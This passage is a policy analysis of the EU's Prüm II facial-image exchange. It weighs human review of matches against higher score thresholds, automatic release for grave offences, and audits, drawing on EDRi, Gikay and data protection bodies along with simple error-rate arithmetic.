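In an April 2022 debate in the Irish parliament, a speaker defended Prüm II on the grounds that there would be "no fully automated exchange" and that an expert would have to verify a match before any personal data could move (Oireachtas, 2022). The second claim was wrong, because the proposal provided for the automatic return of photographs, which are personal data, before anyone had compared the faces. The expert's role had reassured the speaker about a step that would take place without an expert.

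Other critics tried to strengthen the human step. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French member of the European Parliament, wanted to delete "a certain degree of" from the preamble's call for human intervention (Parltrack, *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2021/0410(COD)*). The final preamble omits that phrase.

EDRi (2020) opposed both the automatic disclosure of follow-up data and the addition of faces to the system, and the final text did not satisfy it. EDRi's *Automated data exchange in Prüm II* (2024) still urged Parliament to reject the law, and warned that it could encourage more countries to adopt facial recognition. EDRi had reported in 2020 that 13 member states had no national database of facial images, and that nine of these had no plans for one. If this warning is right, having a person carefully check every request can't solve the problem, because the law also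 leads other countries to build new databases.

It is hard to establish whether the human step helped the law pass. If Parliament would have rejected the exchange of faces without it, the step made that exchange possible. Otherwise, removing the step would only have left people with less protection. EDRi can consistently want to abolish the exchange and to keep a human decision for as long as the exchange exists. Its 2022 paper took a similar approach in asking for safeguards on fingerprints and DNA.

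Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, holds nearly the opposite view. He was writing about British police rather than Prüm II, but his argument applies to any outright ban. He compares campaigns against facial recognition with earlier opposition to security cameras, and says that a ban would have prevented over 900 arrests of wanted people in one year and stopped police from gathering the evidence that lawmakers need to design good rules. The argument about evidence is fair for technology that nobody has used, but it is weaker here because countries can test reviewers on planted matches and learn from domestic searches before they exchange anyone's photograph.

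### Which disputes depend on facts, and which on values

A simple comparison separates the two. Suppose that the police who ran the search have confirmed a match. Releasing the name at once does more good than waiting for an official if:

p × b > (1 − p) × q × h

Here p is the chance that the match is right, b is the benefit of getting the right name sooner, q is the share of wrong names that the official would stop, and h is the harm a wrong name would do. If p is 90 per cent and the official would stop half of the wrong names:

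0.9 × b > 0.1 × 0.5 × h, so b > h ÷ 18

In the kidnapping case, many people would accept this trade. A few hours could save the girl's life, and even a frightening arrest of an innocent man might not seem 18 times as bad as losing those hours. In the shoplifting case, b is close to zero, so waiting is better if the official would stop even a small share of wrong names.

Tests could measure p, how often confirmed matches are wrong, and q, the share of those wrong matches that an official catches. The value of q may be low, since an official who sees neither the still nor the man's other records can stop almost no false matches. In that case, waiting for an official would protect hardly anyone from a false match, and the case for a human decision would rest on preventing disclosures that are unjustified even when the match is right. This formula leaves those disclosures out.

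Comparing b with h is partly a question of values, which better data on reviewers would not settle. Two people could agree on every error rate and still disagree about how many delayed investigations to accept to prevent one wrongful arrest, or whether sending an innocent person's photograph abroad is a harm in itself. EDRi considers sending the photograph an interference with a fundamental right, even if a reviewer discards it a minute later and the person never finds out. Gikay would weigh the risks against the benefits for public safety.

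### Higher thresholds

One alternative to a ban is to release names automatically only for very high scores, so that p is close to one. This would require every country's scores to be on a common scale. The router could provide that scale using the comparison it will already make when police ask for a single ranking.

It is harder to know how high to set the threshold. As Edakoth and colleagues point out, searching a database requires a stricter threshold than checking one claimed identity if both are to have the same chance of a false match. Germany's INPOL database alone holds photographs of about 5.4 million people. For a search of one image per person to return a stranger no more than once in 100 searches, the false match rate would have to be:

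0.01 ÷ 5,400,000 = about one in 540 million

Existing tests can barely measure errors that rare. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Idemia's algorithm included roughly 700 million comparisons in searches for people who were not in the gallery, with no false matches at the best thresholds. By the usual rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a false match rate as high as one in 235 million. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the test involved so few volunteers. A search across Europe would also cover many more people than are in INPOL's files.

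A stricter threshold also misses more culprits, and the few strangers who pass it are such close lookalikes that someone checking afterwards might not notice the mistake. It wouldn't help the perfume thief either, because his name would still go to France if his score were high enough, however trivial the theft.

### Automatic release for grave offences

Governments could instead allow automatic release only for offences such as murder, kidnapping and terrorism. Data protection bodies have long wanted to limit Prüm searches to serious crime, but their proposals were meant to restrict searches and don't imply that names should be released automatically when the crime is serious. EDPB (2022), a statement by the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that only the fight against "serious" crime can justify a serious interference with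 people's rights. It suggests listing the specific crimes that could justify an automated search. The European Data Protection Supervisor also wanted common requirements for the data in the national databases that other countries search, according to eucrim's *EDPS Opinions on the Proposed Police Cooperation Code*.

A grave offence raises the benefit of speed, but it also raises the harm from a wrong name, because police who might send a letter to a suspected shoplifter are more likely to break down a suspected kidnapper's door. The country requesting the name also chooses the offence category. A government looking for a critic could therefore describe that person as a terrorist, and automatic release would remove the official who might have recognised the pretext.

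Urgency would be a better criterion than seriousness. A murder from 15 years ago is as serious as one from last night, but the investigation of the older one can usually wait two days for a name. A country that wanted an exception for faces could limit it to immediate threats to life and require an official to review each release within hours. The French police would get a suspected kidnapper's name at once, and a Polish official could warn them the same evening if the man was in a Polish prison at the time of the kidnapping. But if Poland has an official on duty to do that review, the same person could usually decide whether to release the name before sending it.

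Gikay's proposals for Britain are also graduated, but they increase scrutiny as the risk rises. He would bar police from using facial recognition for some offences and require independent authorisation for certain uses, in addition to the police's own. Applied to cross-border searches, the bar would stop the shoplifting search before any photograph was sent. Prüm II's one-year threshold is meant to do something similar but excludes very little.

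### Compulsory audit

Audits can find problems that nobody could see in a single request. If one police force labels half of its searches "trafficking" but rarely charges anyone with that crime, an auditor with a year's records can spot the pattern. The officials who released the names would have missed it because each saw only one plausible file.

Audits are much worse at protecting a particular person. Suppose ten of 1,000 releases were wrong and auditors examine 1 per cent of the files, the share that British forces are supposed to audit for their own searches. They would have about a 10 per cent chance of examining at least one wrong release, and would need to examine about 260 files to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even then, they might not recognise the error, because a file rarely shows who was really in the still. By the time of the audit, the French police would also have had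 the name for months.

Prüm II's rules on records would also make this difficult. At least every four years, the European Data Protection Supervisor must audit the EU agencies that run the exchange, but those agencies and national police must erase their logs after three years unless a monitoring procedure that has already begun still needs them. If the Supervisor waited the full four years, the logs from the first year would be gone. EDRi warned about this mismatch when the proposal allowed logs to be kept for only one year, and asked for at least four.

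The regulation requires countries to check their own logs frequently and to punish misuse, but it is uncertain whether they will. British rules also called for regular audits, and about three-quarters of police forces could not show that they had done enough of them. A country that replaced its release decisions with audits would rely on the part of the system that police forces seem most likely to neglect.
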